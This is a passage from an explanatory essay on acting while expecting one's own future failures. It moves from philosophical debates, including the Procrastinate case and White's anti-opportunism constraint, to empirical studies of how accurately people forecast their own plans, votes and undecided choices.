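The last two rows use expected value, an approach that White attributes to the philosopher Frank Jackson. With these numbers, Procrastinate should accept if his chance of writing the review is above 60%. If nobody else could review the book properly and declining were worth only 1, any chance above 10% would be enough. If instead his colleague would lose her job without a review, so that accepting and not writing were worth −20, the chance would have to be above about 87%.

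A low chance of success therefore doesn't always mean that you shouldn't try. White imagines a man named Green who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in to confess, he will probably leave without saying a word. Confessing may still be important enough that he should go in.

Both sides of the dispute have awkward consequences. Under possibilism, Procrastinate should accept, however terrible the result will be when he doesn't write. This also seems to conflict with good advice, since a friend who knew him well would tell him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman replied that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. But this reply helps less when Procrastinate advises himself, because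 he can't improve matters by telling himself something he believes is false.

Actualism seems to let people escape a duty by being the sort of person who neglects it. Baker quotes Lloyd Humberstone's example in which you are going to stab the person next to you because he irritates you, and are deciding which knife to use. Given that you are going to stab him, you ought to use the short knife. But it would be absurd to conclude that you ought to stab him with the short knife.

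Jackson and Robert Pargetter held that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but they argued that he could still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review after accepting, so if he did accept and write it, he would have no duty to decline. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) objects that this works only if there is a definite fact about what he would do. If he is merely very unlikely to write, that remains true even if he does write, so the case for declining remains too. The post concludes that he should decline, because he can act on reasons for accepting today, or for writing later, but can't perform the whole sequence at once.

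Baker thinks the dispute is so hard to resolve because ordinary morality contains conflicting principles. In an example he takes from Michael Smith, a tennis player has lost a match and is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. The player clearly has a decisive reason to walk away. But walking away is rude, and it is hard to accept that his own bad temper justifies his rudeness.

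Part of the conflict disappears if we ask what the person can settle now. The man with the knife can put it down at once, and no later change of mind will undo that, but nothing Procrastinate decides today will get the review written three months from now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes securitism, a family of views on which your options now are the courses of action you can ensure by what you intend now. Suppose Procrastinate would write the review if he sincerely decided to, and would fail to write it only because he is about to accept with no intention of writing. Securitists say he should then decide to write, and accept.

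White draws a similar line. What you have most reason to do can depend on what you will be willing to do later, but not on what you are willing to do at that moment. This rules out the gambler's remark if he could put the money out of his own reach today. It allows Procrastinate to treat whether he will write as a fact when he answers the editor, even though, if he accepts, he will have to choose whether to write every day afterwards.

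### Coping with a failure and giving in to it

Marušić objects to using evidence in this way even when the act is in the future. If it is up to you what you will do, he thinks you should decide, and he calls it "epistemic evasion" to settle the question by looking at the evidence instead. In White's Mother's Day example, you expect to say something cruel if you phone your mother. On Marušić's view, if you relied on that expectation, you would be treating your own words as if somebody else were going to choose them.

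White replies that you can predict that you would be cruel and fully accept that you would be to blame for it. You doubt only that a resolution made now would last once your mother asked about your love life again. He agrees that this is a fault you have to deal with. You might send her an email instead, which would disappoint her but hurt her less than a cruel phone call.

However, White doesn't think expected failures should always count in this way. In one example, a friend has trusted Pierre with an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and is almost certain to reveal this one eventually, so he reasons that he may as well tell it now, while it will make him popular with the people he is talking to. In another example, a man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet expects to give it up before it does him much good, so he sees no point in refusing the extra-cheese pizza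 at lunch.

Pierre's forecast may be as good as yours about the phone call, and he may be right that it is better to betray his friend and become popular than to betray her for nothing. White argues that you are coping with your failing, whereas Pierre is merely acquiescing in his. Ideally, you should have phoned and been kind to protect your mother's feelings, and your email also protects them. Telling the secret is wrong because it betrays Pierre's friend, and he does nothing to prevent that betrayal when he tells it. It would also be wrong for him to tell the secret to cheer up someone who was feeling low, so selfishness isn't the explanation.

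White turns this into a rule he calls an anti-opportunism constraint. You may choose a second-best course because you expect to fail at the best one, but only if you can justify the choice without counting any advantage the second-best course has over the best one. Pierre can't count his popularity, because it is an advantage of telling the secret over keeping it, and his duty to his friend already outweighs it. You can count your mother's feelings, because a kind phone call would serve them even better than an email.

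The rule can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose he has a 70% chance of writing the review, and declining would also spare him months of emails from the editor, which is worth 2 to him. If he accepts, he will get the emails whether or not he writes the review.

| | Accepting | Declining |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the review | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 6 |
| Relief from the emails | 0 | 2 |
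| Total expected value | 7 | 8 |

On a simple calculation of expected value, he should decline. But if he could rely on himself to write, the excellent review would be worth 10, and a passable one with no emails would be worth 8. Avoiding the emails is therefore an advantage he would ideally give up, so under White's rule he can't count it now. Without it, accepting is worth 7 and declining is worth 6, so he should accept. If his chance of writing were only 30%, accepting would be worth 3 and declining would still be worth 6, so he could decline for his colleague's sake.

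Someone who cares only about results will ask why Procrastinate should ignore a real benefit. White answers that Procrastinate would otherwise be treating his own weakness as a piece of luck, because it would let him have something that a more reliable person would have to go without. This explains what is wrong with Pierre, but the rule can also require people to choose an option with a lower expected value, which White accepts. He adds that the rule would make no difference if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness, but he thinks that view of reasons is implausible.

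### Unreliability and difficulty

Hieronymi instead diagnoses Procrastinate as disunited, because he can't count on his later self to act on the reasons he recognises now. He has evidence that he won't write the review, but practical reasons to write it. In her happy cases, such as the adoption, evidence and practical reasons support the same answer. She regards Procrastinate's disunity as an ordinary kind of weakness of will. Unlike the gambler, he isn't deceiving himself.

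The best remedy is to arrange things so that what you decide and what you predict agree again. A parent who thinks she should let her child cry, but knows she won't manage it, can leave the child with her partner and go out. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Procrastinate could bet someone that he will finish on time. If none of this would work, Hieronymi thinks he should decline, because relying on determination alone would be irresponsible when a colleague would suffer if he failed.

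Hieronymi agrees with White that Pierre behaves badly, but she doesn't think his mistake is his attitude to his own flaw. She thinks his mistake is that he considers telling the secret later a poor decision, yet acts now on the same kinds of reasons that would make it poor. She supports this with a variation that White mentions, in which Pierre tells the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out when it would do his friend far more harm. He is still planning around his own weakness and still betraying his friend, but both philosophers think he may be justified. So including a poor decision in your plans can't always be bad faith. White and Hieronymi give the same verdicts on these cases, but her version has the advantage that Pierre can be at fault without having any view of his own character.

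Marušić proposes treating evidence of likely failure as a sign of difficulty, to be used in planning but not in forecasting. Marušić and Schwenkler explain part of the proposal's appeal by comparing two things that could keep a runner out of a marathon. An ankle injury would give her a reason not to run, and her decision to run can allow for that from the start. Simply wanting to stay in bed on the day would give her no such reason, so she can prepare for the temptation but shouldn't plan to give in to it.

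Pierre and the dieter ignore this advice, because they treat a temptation they ought to resist as if it were an injury. Procrastinate could follow it by asking whether the review is worth the effort and, if so, how to make sure he finishes. But Hieronymi doubts that difficulty is his problem. Writing the review may be easy, and it might even be his least troublesome option if he could count on himself to do it. He needs to predict how unreliable he will be.

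The two ideas work best together. When Procrastinate is choosing how to get the review written, he can learn from his past delays what to guard against. When he is answering an editor who could ask someone else, he also needs an honest estimate of whether his precautions will work.

### Keys, penalties, promises and "I might"

Suppose Jonas drives to his sister's party and gives her his car keys when he arrives, because he expects to drink more than he means to. Ideally he would drink very little and drive home. By handing over the keys, he accepts the cost of a taxi to protect other people on the road, and protecting them is also a reason to stay sober if he is driving. This is a clear case of coping. Jackson and Pargetter, whom Baker quotes, thought possibilism was absurd partly because it would make it wrong even to ask yourself, before arranging a taxi, whether you will drink too much.

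The same forecast wouldn't justify everything Jonas might do because of it. If his doctor has told him not to drink, he might think, "I'm going to get drunk anyway, so I'll hand over the keys and start on the whisky." Handing over the keys is still sensible, but starting on the whisky repeats the dieter's mistake with the pizza, since the pleasure of drinking it was never a good enough reason to ignore the doctor.

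A penalty for missing a deadline can make a person more likely to meet it. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson (2009) use strategies against procrastination as their main examples of what they call the extended will. Suppose that Procrastinate gives a friend some money to keep if he misses the deadline, and that losing it has a value of −2 for him. If this raises his chance of writing the review from 30% to 80%, accepting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, which is more than the 6 he would get by declining. His forecast has led him to a plan under which he will probably do what he ought to do.

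White calls such measures agency-supporting acts, and he wonders whether people should give less weight to what these acts would make them lose if they failed to follow through. His example is Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably start again and would then save about $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, so the rule against opportunism doesn't forbid keeping the packet. Yet it will be within reach whenever she craves a cigarette. Keeping an expensive ashtray for the same reason would be less worrying.

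White isn't sure we need a second rule to explain this. Throwing the cigarettes away makes Patty more likely to quit, and even a small increase may be worth more than $10. The second rule would make a difference in closer cases. If the penalty raised Procrastinate's chance of writing only to 65%, accepting would be worth 6.5 − 0.35 × 2 = 5.8, so he should decline. If he ignored the possible penalty, accepting would be worth 6.5, so he should accept. Ignoring the penalty completely seems to go too far, since he may really incur it.

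Declining to make a promise can also be a responsible use of a forecast. Suppose Jonas's sister asks Mira to promise to bring the cake. Mira sometimes stays at home after deciding to go, and if she does that after promising, there will be no cake. She can tell the sister this and suggest asking Petra instead. Hieronymi similarly remarks that Pierre shouldn't promise to keep a secret. But if it is Mira's turn to bring the cake, she can't count her dislike of baking as a further reason to decline, because it isn't a good enough reason to miss her turn.

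Mira's record counts for less if she has already promised. White quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who says that if someone tells you that you ought to save a drowning child, "but I'm not gonna" barely makes sense as a reply. Similarly, Mira can't get out of a promise by saying that she is unreliable on Fridays. She can still use the forecast to warn the sister early, or ask Jonas to collect her and the cake.

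Finally, suppose the sister asks Mira whether she will bring the cake, and Mira says, "I might." She could easily decide now, but she answers this way so that nobody can complain, whatever she does. If she had declined, the sister would have asked Petra, but now the sister may end up with two cakes or none. Mira is keeping her evening free by leaving the sister with that risk, and her unreliability doesn't justify doing so. Like the gambler, she is also talking about what may happen when she could settle it.

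This depends on whether the sister needs an answer. Like Yablo's debtor, who didn't yet owe the money, Mira is free to leave her plans open if nobody is relying on her. Even when somebody is, she can say "I might" without using it as an excuse. If she tells the sister, "I might come, but ask Petra to bring the cake," the sister can plan around Mira's doubt about herself.

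## How accurate people's forecasts of their own choices are

Mira's warning about the cake helps Jonas's sister only if Mira is roughly right about how often she stays at home. Psychologists test forecasts like hers by asking people how likely they are to do something and later checking whether they did it. Most of these studies look at things people had decided or at least wanted to do, though a few look at people who said they hadn't made up their minds.

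### Plans that people meant to carry out

An experimenter outside a large hardware store asked shoppers who had bought supplies for a home or garden project how likely they were to finish it within 30 days (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014, *On the psychology of self-prediction*). Nearly two-thirds of the 211 who answered said 100%. The researchers reached 130 of these shoppers a month later. The 130 had given themselves a 92% chance on average, and 75% of them had finished. Even among the 87 in this group who had said 100%, 13 had not finished.

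These shoppers had already taken a first step by buying what they needed, so the researchers next studied plans that people had neither started nor scheduled. They interviewed 314 adults from the telephone directory for Waterloo Region in Ontario. Each person named a household project or a leisure activity, such as a weekend away, that they hoped to complete within three months. One of the researchers later reported in The Conversation that people gave themselves, on average, about a two-thirds chance of succeeding, but fewer than a third did.

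| | Hardware shoppers | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 30 days | 3 months |
| People reached again | 130 | 266 |
| Average forecast | 92% | 67% |
| Share who finished | 75% | 31% |
| Overestimate | 17 points | 36 points |

People were as confident about household projects as about leisure activities. Older people did no better than younger ones, despite having had more chances to learn from their mistakes. Those aged 40 and over overestimated by 38 percentage points, and those under 40 by 33.

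The telephone survey probably mixes firm plans with vague ones, since the interviewer asked only for something people hoped to complete. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the strength of their intention at about 8 on average, while the shoppers rated theirs above 9. The researchers also relied on people's own reports of whether they had finished, so any exaggeration would have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

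### Reading the forecast off the intention

Koehler and Poon had proposed an explanation in an earlier paper. When someone asks how likely you are to paint the living room, you can easily tell how strongly you intend to do it, but the probability is hard to work out. You therefore start from the strength of your intention and adjust for other things that affect whether you'll do it, but you don't adjust enough.

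One of their experiments supports this. They invited university students to take part in an online survey that would begin two weeks later. They told some students that a researcher could not complete her project without them, and others only that taking part would be helpful. The first group had stronger intentions and gave higher forecasts, but they were hardly more likely to take part. Students who got an email reminder on the day were much more likely to take part. They had all known in advance whether they would get one, but this barely affected their forecasts.

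People might instead forget about obstacles, or think of them but underestimate them. Poon and colleagues tested the first possibility by asking some people to rate possible obstacles and competing demands before making their forecasts, and others to do so afterwards. If people normally forget about obstacles, those who rated them first should have been less confident. Among the shoppers, those who rated obstacles first gave an average forecast of 89%, against 92% for the others. In the telephone survey, those who rated obstacles first were slightly more confident, at 69% against 64%. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

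To test the second alternative, the researchers asked the telephone respondents three months later how much obstacles and competing demands had mattered. People who had underestimated them should have given higher ratings the second time. On a ten-point scale, the average rating rose from 5.8 to 6.0 for obstacles and from 6.3 to 6.5 for competing demands, but neither change was statistically significant. Combining people's forecasts with their ratings of obstacles also didn't improve predictions of who would finish, which suggests that people had already allowed for the obstacles they could foresee.

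People did not account for how often they fail to act on strong intentions. In the telephone survey, as intentions got stronger, forecasts rose more steeply than the rate of finishing did. The published regression implies that someone who rated her intention at 5 overestimated her chance of finishing by about 25 points, while someone who rated it at 10 overestimated by about 43. The evidence from the shoppers is weaker because nearly 80% of them gave the highest rating, so there were few people with lower ratings to compare them with.

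A third study looked only at how people make forecasts. The researchers asked 266 students how likely they were to give blood by the end of the year, about eight months away. Some first went through a list of things that could help or hinder them, such as going with friends or forgetting the date. These students agreed more readily than the others that something might prevent them from giving blood. But their forecasts were no lower, and were just as closely related to how strongly they intended to give blood.

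People may have treated the two questions as the same and reported the strength of their intention instead of a probability. The researchers tried to prevent this by asking both questions and wording them differently. There is some evidence that this worked, because the forecasts were better than the intention ratings at predicting who would finish. Among the shoppers, the correlation with finishing was 0.36 for forecasts and 0.22 for intention ratings. In the telephone survey, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.22, and the difference was less clear.

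Still, a shopper who says "100%" with a tin of paint in her hand may be partly expressing a decision. Marušić would see nothing wrong with that, since he thinks people should settle whether they will do something by deciding whether to do it. But her sister, who is waiting to sleep in the spare room, should take "100%" to mean about 85%.

Overconfidence can also stop people from getting help, because someone who expects to succeed anyway has little reason to pay for it. The Conversation describes a study in which students who had to report their savings progress every two weeks were more successful than students who made no reports, although both groups had given identical forecasts at the start. The researchers then offered other students a subscription to the programme. These students wanted to save around US$5,000 on average, but the typical student would not pay more than a dollar to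 join.

According to the US National Cancer Institute, intentions predict health behaviour well compared with other measures, although they leave 70% to 80% of the variation between people unexplained. Intentions predict better when they have stayed the same for a long time. If Mira has intended to go to the party since Wednesday of last week, that is better evidence that she will go than how strongly she feels about it this afternoon.

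### What "yes" and "no" can reveal

Many surveys ask only whether people expect to do something, without asking for a probability. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, works out how much the answers could reveal even if each person knew exactly how likely she was to act, and said "yes" if acting was more likely than not. Her "yes" would then tell you only that the chance is at least one half. If everyone in a group had a 51% chance of acting, they would all say "yes" and only about half of them would act, even though nobody had misjudged their chances.

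The same reasoning gives limits on the share of a whole group who will act. Let *q* be the share of people who say "yes". The share who act is lowest, at *q*/2, if everyone who said "yes" has a one-half chance of acting and everyone who said "no" has no chance. It is highest, at *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2, if everyone who said "yes" is certain to act and everyone who said "no" has a one-half chance. The gap between these limits is always one half, however many people answer.

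Manski compared these limits with a survey of Americans who had left high school in 1972. In autumn 1973 they said what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Among the men, 43% expected to be taking academic courses, which implied that between 22% and 72% would be. The actual figure was 33%, well within the limits, although a tenth of the men seem to have changed their plans. But of the men who expected to take vocational or technical courses, only 16% did, whereas at least 50% would have if they had judged their own chances perfectly.

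Surveys about having children gave similarly mixed results. Of the women who said in 1970 that they intended to have more children, 66% had at least one in the next five years, compared with 12% of those who said they didn't. Both figures are within Manski's limits. However, only 41% of the women who intended to have their next child within two years did so. Manski points out that a single event affecting everyone could also push results outside the limits, but he could think of no obvious event to explain the results for the vocational courses.

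His argument is a good reason not to treat every broken "yes" as a failure of self-knowledge. It doesn't explain the errors of the people in the telephone survey, though, because they gave probabilities. If their probabilities had been right, about 67% of them would have finished, unless something had disrupted most of their plans at once.

Some surveys let people answer "uncertain", which helps only if everyone uses the word in the same way. Suppose Mira says "uncertain" whenever her chance is between 30% and 70%, and Petra says it whenever hers is between 5% and 95%. Someone who doesn't know these ranges can't tell much from their answers. "I might" is at least as vague, which is one reason Jonas has to ask Mira what she means by it.

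Manski also distinguishes asking people what they expect to choose from asking what they would choose if they had to commit now. The honest answers can differ. In his example, a candidate will have a medical examination before the election, and you prefer her to her rival unless she is seriously ill. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she is healthy. Electing her rather than her rival would be better by 1 if she is healthy and worse by 5 if she is ill. You expect to vote for her, because you will probably learn that she is healthy. But if you had to vote today, the expected difference would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so her rival would be the better choice.

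### People who have not decided

In late 2007, residents of Vicenza, Italy, were arguing about a plan to enlarge a US military base in the city. For *Automatic Mental Associations Predict Future Choices of Undecided Decision-Makers*, Galdi, Arcuri and Gawronski (2008) asked 129 residents whether they were for the plan, against it or undecided. They also answered ten questions about the consequences they expected and took a computer test.

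In the test, people pressed keys to sort pictures of the base and positive and negative words as quickly as they could. Someone who sorts faster and more accurately when the base shares a key with positive words rather than negative ones probably associates the base with good things. Psychologists call such associations automatic because they come to mind unintentionally and are hard to control, and a person may have them without endorsing them.

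A week later the residents took the test and answered the questions again. All 96 who had been decided the first time gave the same answer. Of the 33 who had been undecided, 9 were now for the plan, 10 were against it and 14 were still undecided. Among these 33, the first test helped predict the second answer, but their stated beliefs about the consequences did not clearly help. Among the 96, stated beliefs predicted the later answer and the test did not improve the prediction. Galdi and colleagues conclude that a person can reach a decision before she is aware of it.

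Medical Xpress' *Implicit political attitudes can predict future voting behavior* (2008) describes an earlier study in which Arcuri and other researchers questioned 74 people a month before an election and gave them a similar test. The results also helped to predict how people would vote, even when they believed they were undecided.

Later research on elections has had mixed results. *Do Implicit Attitudes Predict Actual Voting Behavior Particularly for Undecided Voters?* (Friese, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports two studies in two countries with different political systems. People's stated attitudes predicted their votes better than their automatic attitudes did, whether or not they had decided how to vote. Automatic attitudes also predicted votes better for decided voters than for undecided ones, the opposite of what the Vicenza study suggests. However, Livio Raccuia (2016) reported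 that a test of automatic attitudes predicted the votes of both decided and undecided people in Swiss referendums.

The Vicenza result is the least secure of these, because it depends on what 33 people told a researcher rather than on what they did. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that the undecided residents had secretly decided. The researchers didn't find that these residents had stopped weighing the question or begun to plan around an answer, and 14 of them were still undecided a week later. It is also possible to predict someone's answer before they have decided, as Jonas can predict that Petra will come to a party she hasn't yet thought about.

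Galdi and her colleagues suggest that a person who associates the base with good things may give more weight to favourable news about it, and that this news may then persuade her. Western University describes a later study by much the same team in which undecided people looked for information that confirmed their gut reactions and avoided information that might challenge them. If this is how it happens, they were undecided at the start and made up their minds later from one-sided information, and a friend with a good argument for the other side could have changed the outcome.

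So the evidence supports, at most, the claim that undecided people have a leaning. This fits Liu and Price's account, in which someone who is deliberating may already be more inclined towards one option. But she may not be aware of that leaning, and the elections studied by Friese and colleagues suggest that a sorting test is not a dependable way to find it. For most undecided people, what they did last time may be a better guide.

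### Forecasts compared with the record

Voting is a good test of people's forecasts because American states record who voted, so researchers don't have to rely on people's own reports. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared these records with 29,403 interviews from before three elections. The table shows the share of people giving each answer who then voted.

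| Answer before the election | Presidential election, 2008 | New Jersey, 2009 | Wisconsin recall, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, or the most certain answer offered | 87% | 46% | 83% |
| Probably | 74% | Not offered | 60% |
| 50–50 | 67% | Not offered | 45% |
| No | 55% | 29% | 40% |
| Don't know | 76% | 42% | 51% |

People who were more confident that they would vote were more likely to do so, but many predictions were wrong. In New Jersey, fewer than half of those who said they would vote did so. The researchers had interviewed only Black and Hispanic citizens who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, so most were occasional voters. In the presidential election, more than half of those who said they would not vote voted anyway.

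This second error is the opposite of the optimism in the telephone survey. Some people may have said "no" to get rid of the interviewer or to complain about politics. Others may have overlooked something that would make them more likely to vote, such as a campaign contacting them or most of their friends voting, just as the students ignored the email reminder when they made their forecasts.

Past behaviour was a better guide. The next table includes only people who put their chances of voting at 50–50, grouped by how many of the previous two comparable elections they had voted in.

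| Votes in two earlier elections | Voted in 2008 | Voted in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 28% |
| One | 72% | 46% |
| Two | 81% | 73% |

Some people in Wisconsin said their chance of voting was "50–50". This was about right for those who had voted in one of the two earlier elections, but others who gave the same answer had chances close to one in four or four in five. In all three elections Rogers and Aida studied, past voting predicted turnout better than people's forecasts did. In 2008, for example, their statistical model explained 10.8% of the variation in turnout when it included past votes, 4.0% when it included forecasts, and 12.3% when it included both, so the forecasts added some information.

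The researchers tested whether people forecast poorly because they didn't think of their own record. In Wisconsin, they asked half of the people whether they had voted in an election that April before asking whether they would vote in the recall election. The other half answered in the opposite order. About 80% correctly remembered whether they had voted in April, but recalling this first didn't make forecasts more accurate, and 80% were right in both groups. As with obstacles, people seem able to recall their record without giving it enough weight in their forecasts.

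Strangers can sometimes improve on a person's own forecast. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers reports two studies in which campaign callers estimated whether the people they had just spoken to would vote. In both studies, fewer than half of the people who said they would vote did so, according to Harvard Kennedy School. In the larger study, people the callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as people they rated as unlikely to. The callers knew almost nothing about these people but picked up signs of uncertainty or deception in their voices, so some people were probably less sure than they said.

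People also predict other people's behavior differently from their own. In research by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), cited by Poon and colleagues, people overestimated how generously they would give to charity. Other studies found that people are more likely to allow for interruptions when predicting how long someone else's task will take than when predicting their own. One explanation is that people predict their own actions by imagining themselves doing them, and usually leave out what might go wrong. When predicting what someone else will do, they are more likely to consider how similar cases turned out.

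One way to score forecasts is to count a finished plan as 1 and an unfinished one as 0, then average the squared differences between the forecasts and the results. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. The averages and correlations published for the telephone survey give a score of about 0.35, so the respondents as a group would have done better if they had all said "50%". Someone who said "31%" for everyone would have scored 0.21, though nobody knew that figure in advance. The hardware shoppers scored about 0.19, about the same as someone who said "75%" for all of them.

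A listener who knew to lower the telephone forecasts a great deal could still have used them. According to the published regression, people who said "100%" finished about half the time, and people who said "50%" finished a little under a fifth of the time.

To weigh Mira's estimate against her record, Jonas should start from the five parties in ten and move part of the way towards what she says. He should move further if she tells him something the record doesn't include, such as that her old friend is coming. The voting studies may overstate how well records usually predict choices, because elections resemble one another and Mira's choices may not. If she were planning to paint her living room for the first time, she would have no record, so Jonas could ask how often other people finish such projects.

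### Keeping a record of one's own forecasts

To find out how reliable her forecasts are, Mira could list her plans for the week every Monday, give each one a probability, and check the following Monday which ones she carried out. Each item has to be definite enough to check, such as "mend the bike" rather than "get organised". After a few weeks she could test her calibration, which is how well her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, she will have done about 70% of the things she gave a 70% chance.

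The table shows twenty invented forecasts from Mira's first month.

| Her forecast | Number of plans | Number she should expect to do | Number she did | Share she did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 7.2 | 5 | 63% |
| 70% | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 60% |
| 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 50% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 33% |
| All | 20 | 13.3 | 11 | 55% |

Mira gets the third column by multiplying each forecast by the number of plans. She expected to do about 13 things and did 11, which is fairly close. But she was overconfident about the plans she felt surest of, and did only five of the eight she had rated at 90%. This is what one would expect if she was basing her forecasts on her intentions. Her score is 0.27, slightly worse than if she had written "50%" beside every plan.

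She shouldn't conclude too much from eight plans. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, she would carry out five or fewer about 4% of the time. That seems like strong evidence that she was overconfident, but the plans may not have been independent, since a single cold in the second week could have caused all three failures. A few months of records would show whether she is usually overconfident or was unlucky. Until then, she might write "80%" when she feels like writing "90%".

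To be useful, forecasts must be well calibrated and also give higher numbers to the plans a person carries out than to the ones they don't. If Mira wrote "55%" beside all twenty plans, her forecasts would match her overall results, but nobody could tell from them whether she was more likely to visit the dentist or mend her bike.

Keeping the record may also change what she does. *Promoting the Return of Lapsed Blood Donors* (2014) describes the question–behaviour effect, in which measuring people's intentions makes them more likely to act. The effect has appeared in studies of blood donation, cancer screening and other behaviours, though not in every study. MarketingProfs, a site for marketers, summarises research in which asking customers about their intentions increased purchases among those who meant to buy and reduced them among those who didn't. Being asked seems to have reminded people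 of what they already intended.

Because of this effect, the telephone survey may understate how overconfident people are, since the interview itself could have prompted some of them to book the weekend away. The effect could also change Mira's results, because her forecasts, like the sister's forecast for the party, could influence what she does. She may go to the dentist partly because she wrote "90%" beside it and doesn't want to spoil her record, and she may put off phoning her aunt, which she gave "20%", for the same reason.

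She can reduce this by covering the numbers until the end of the week. But she would still know what was on the list, and making the list may be enough to get her to the dentist. That doesn't matter if she mainly wants to get more done, but her figures will describe weeks when she writes her plans down, and she should expect to do less in weeks when she doesn't.
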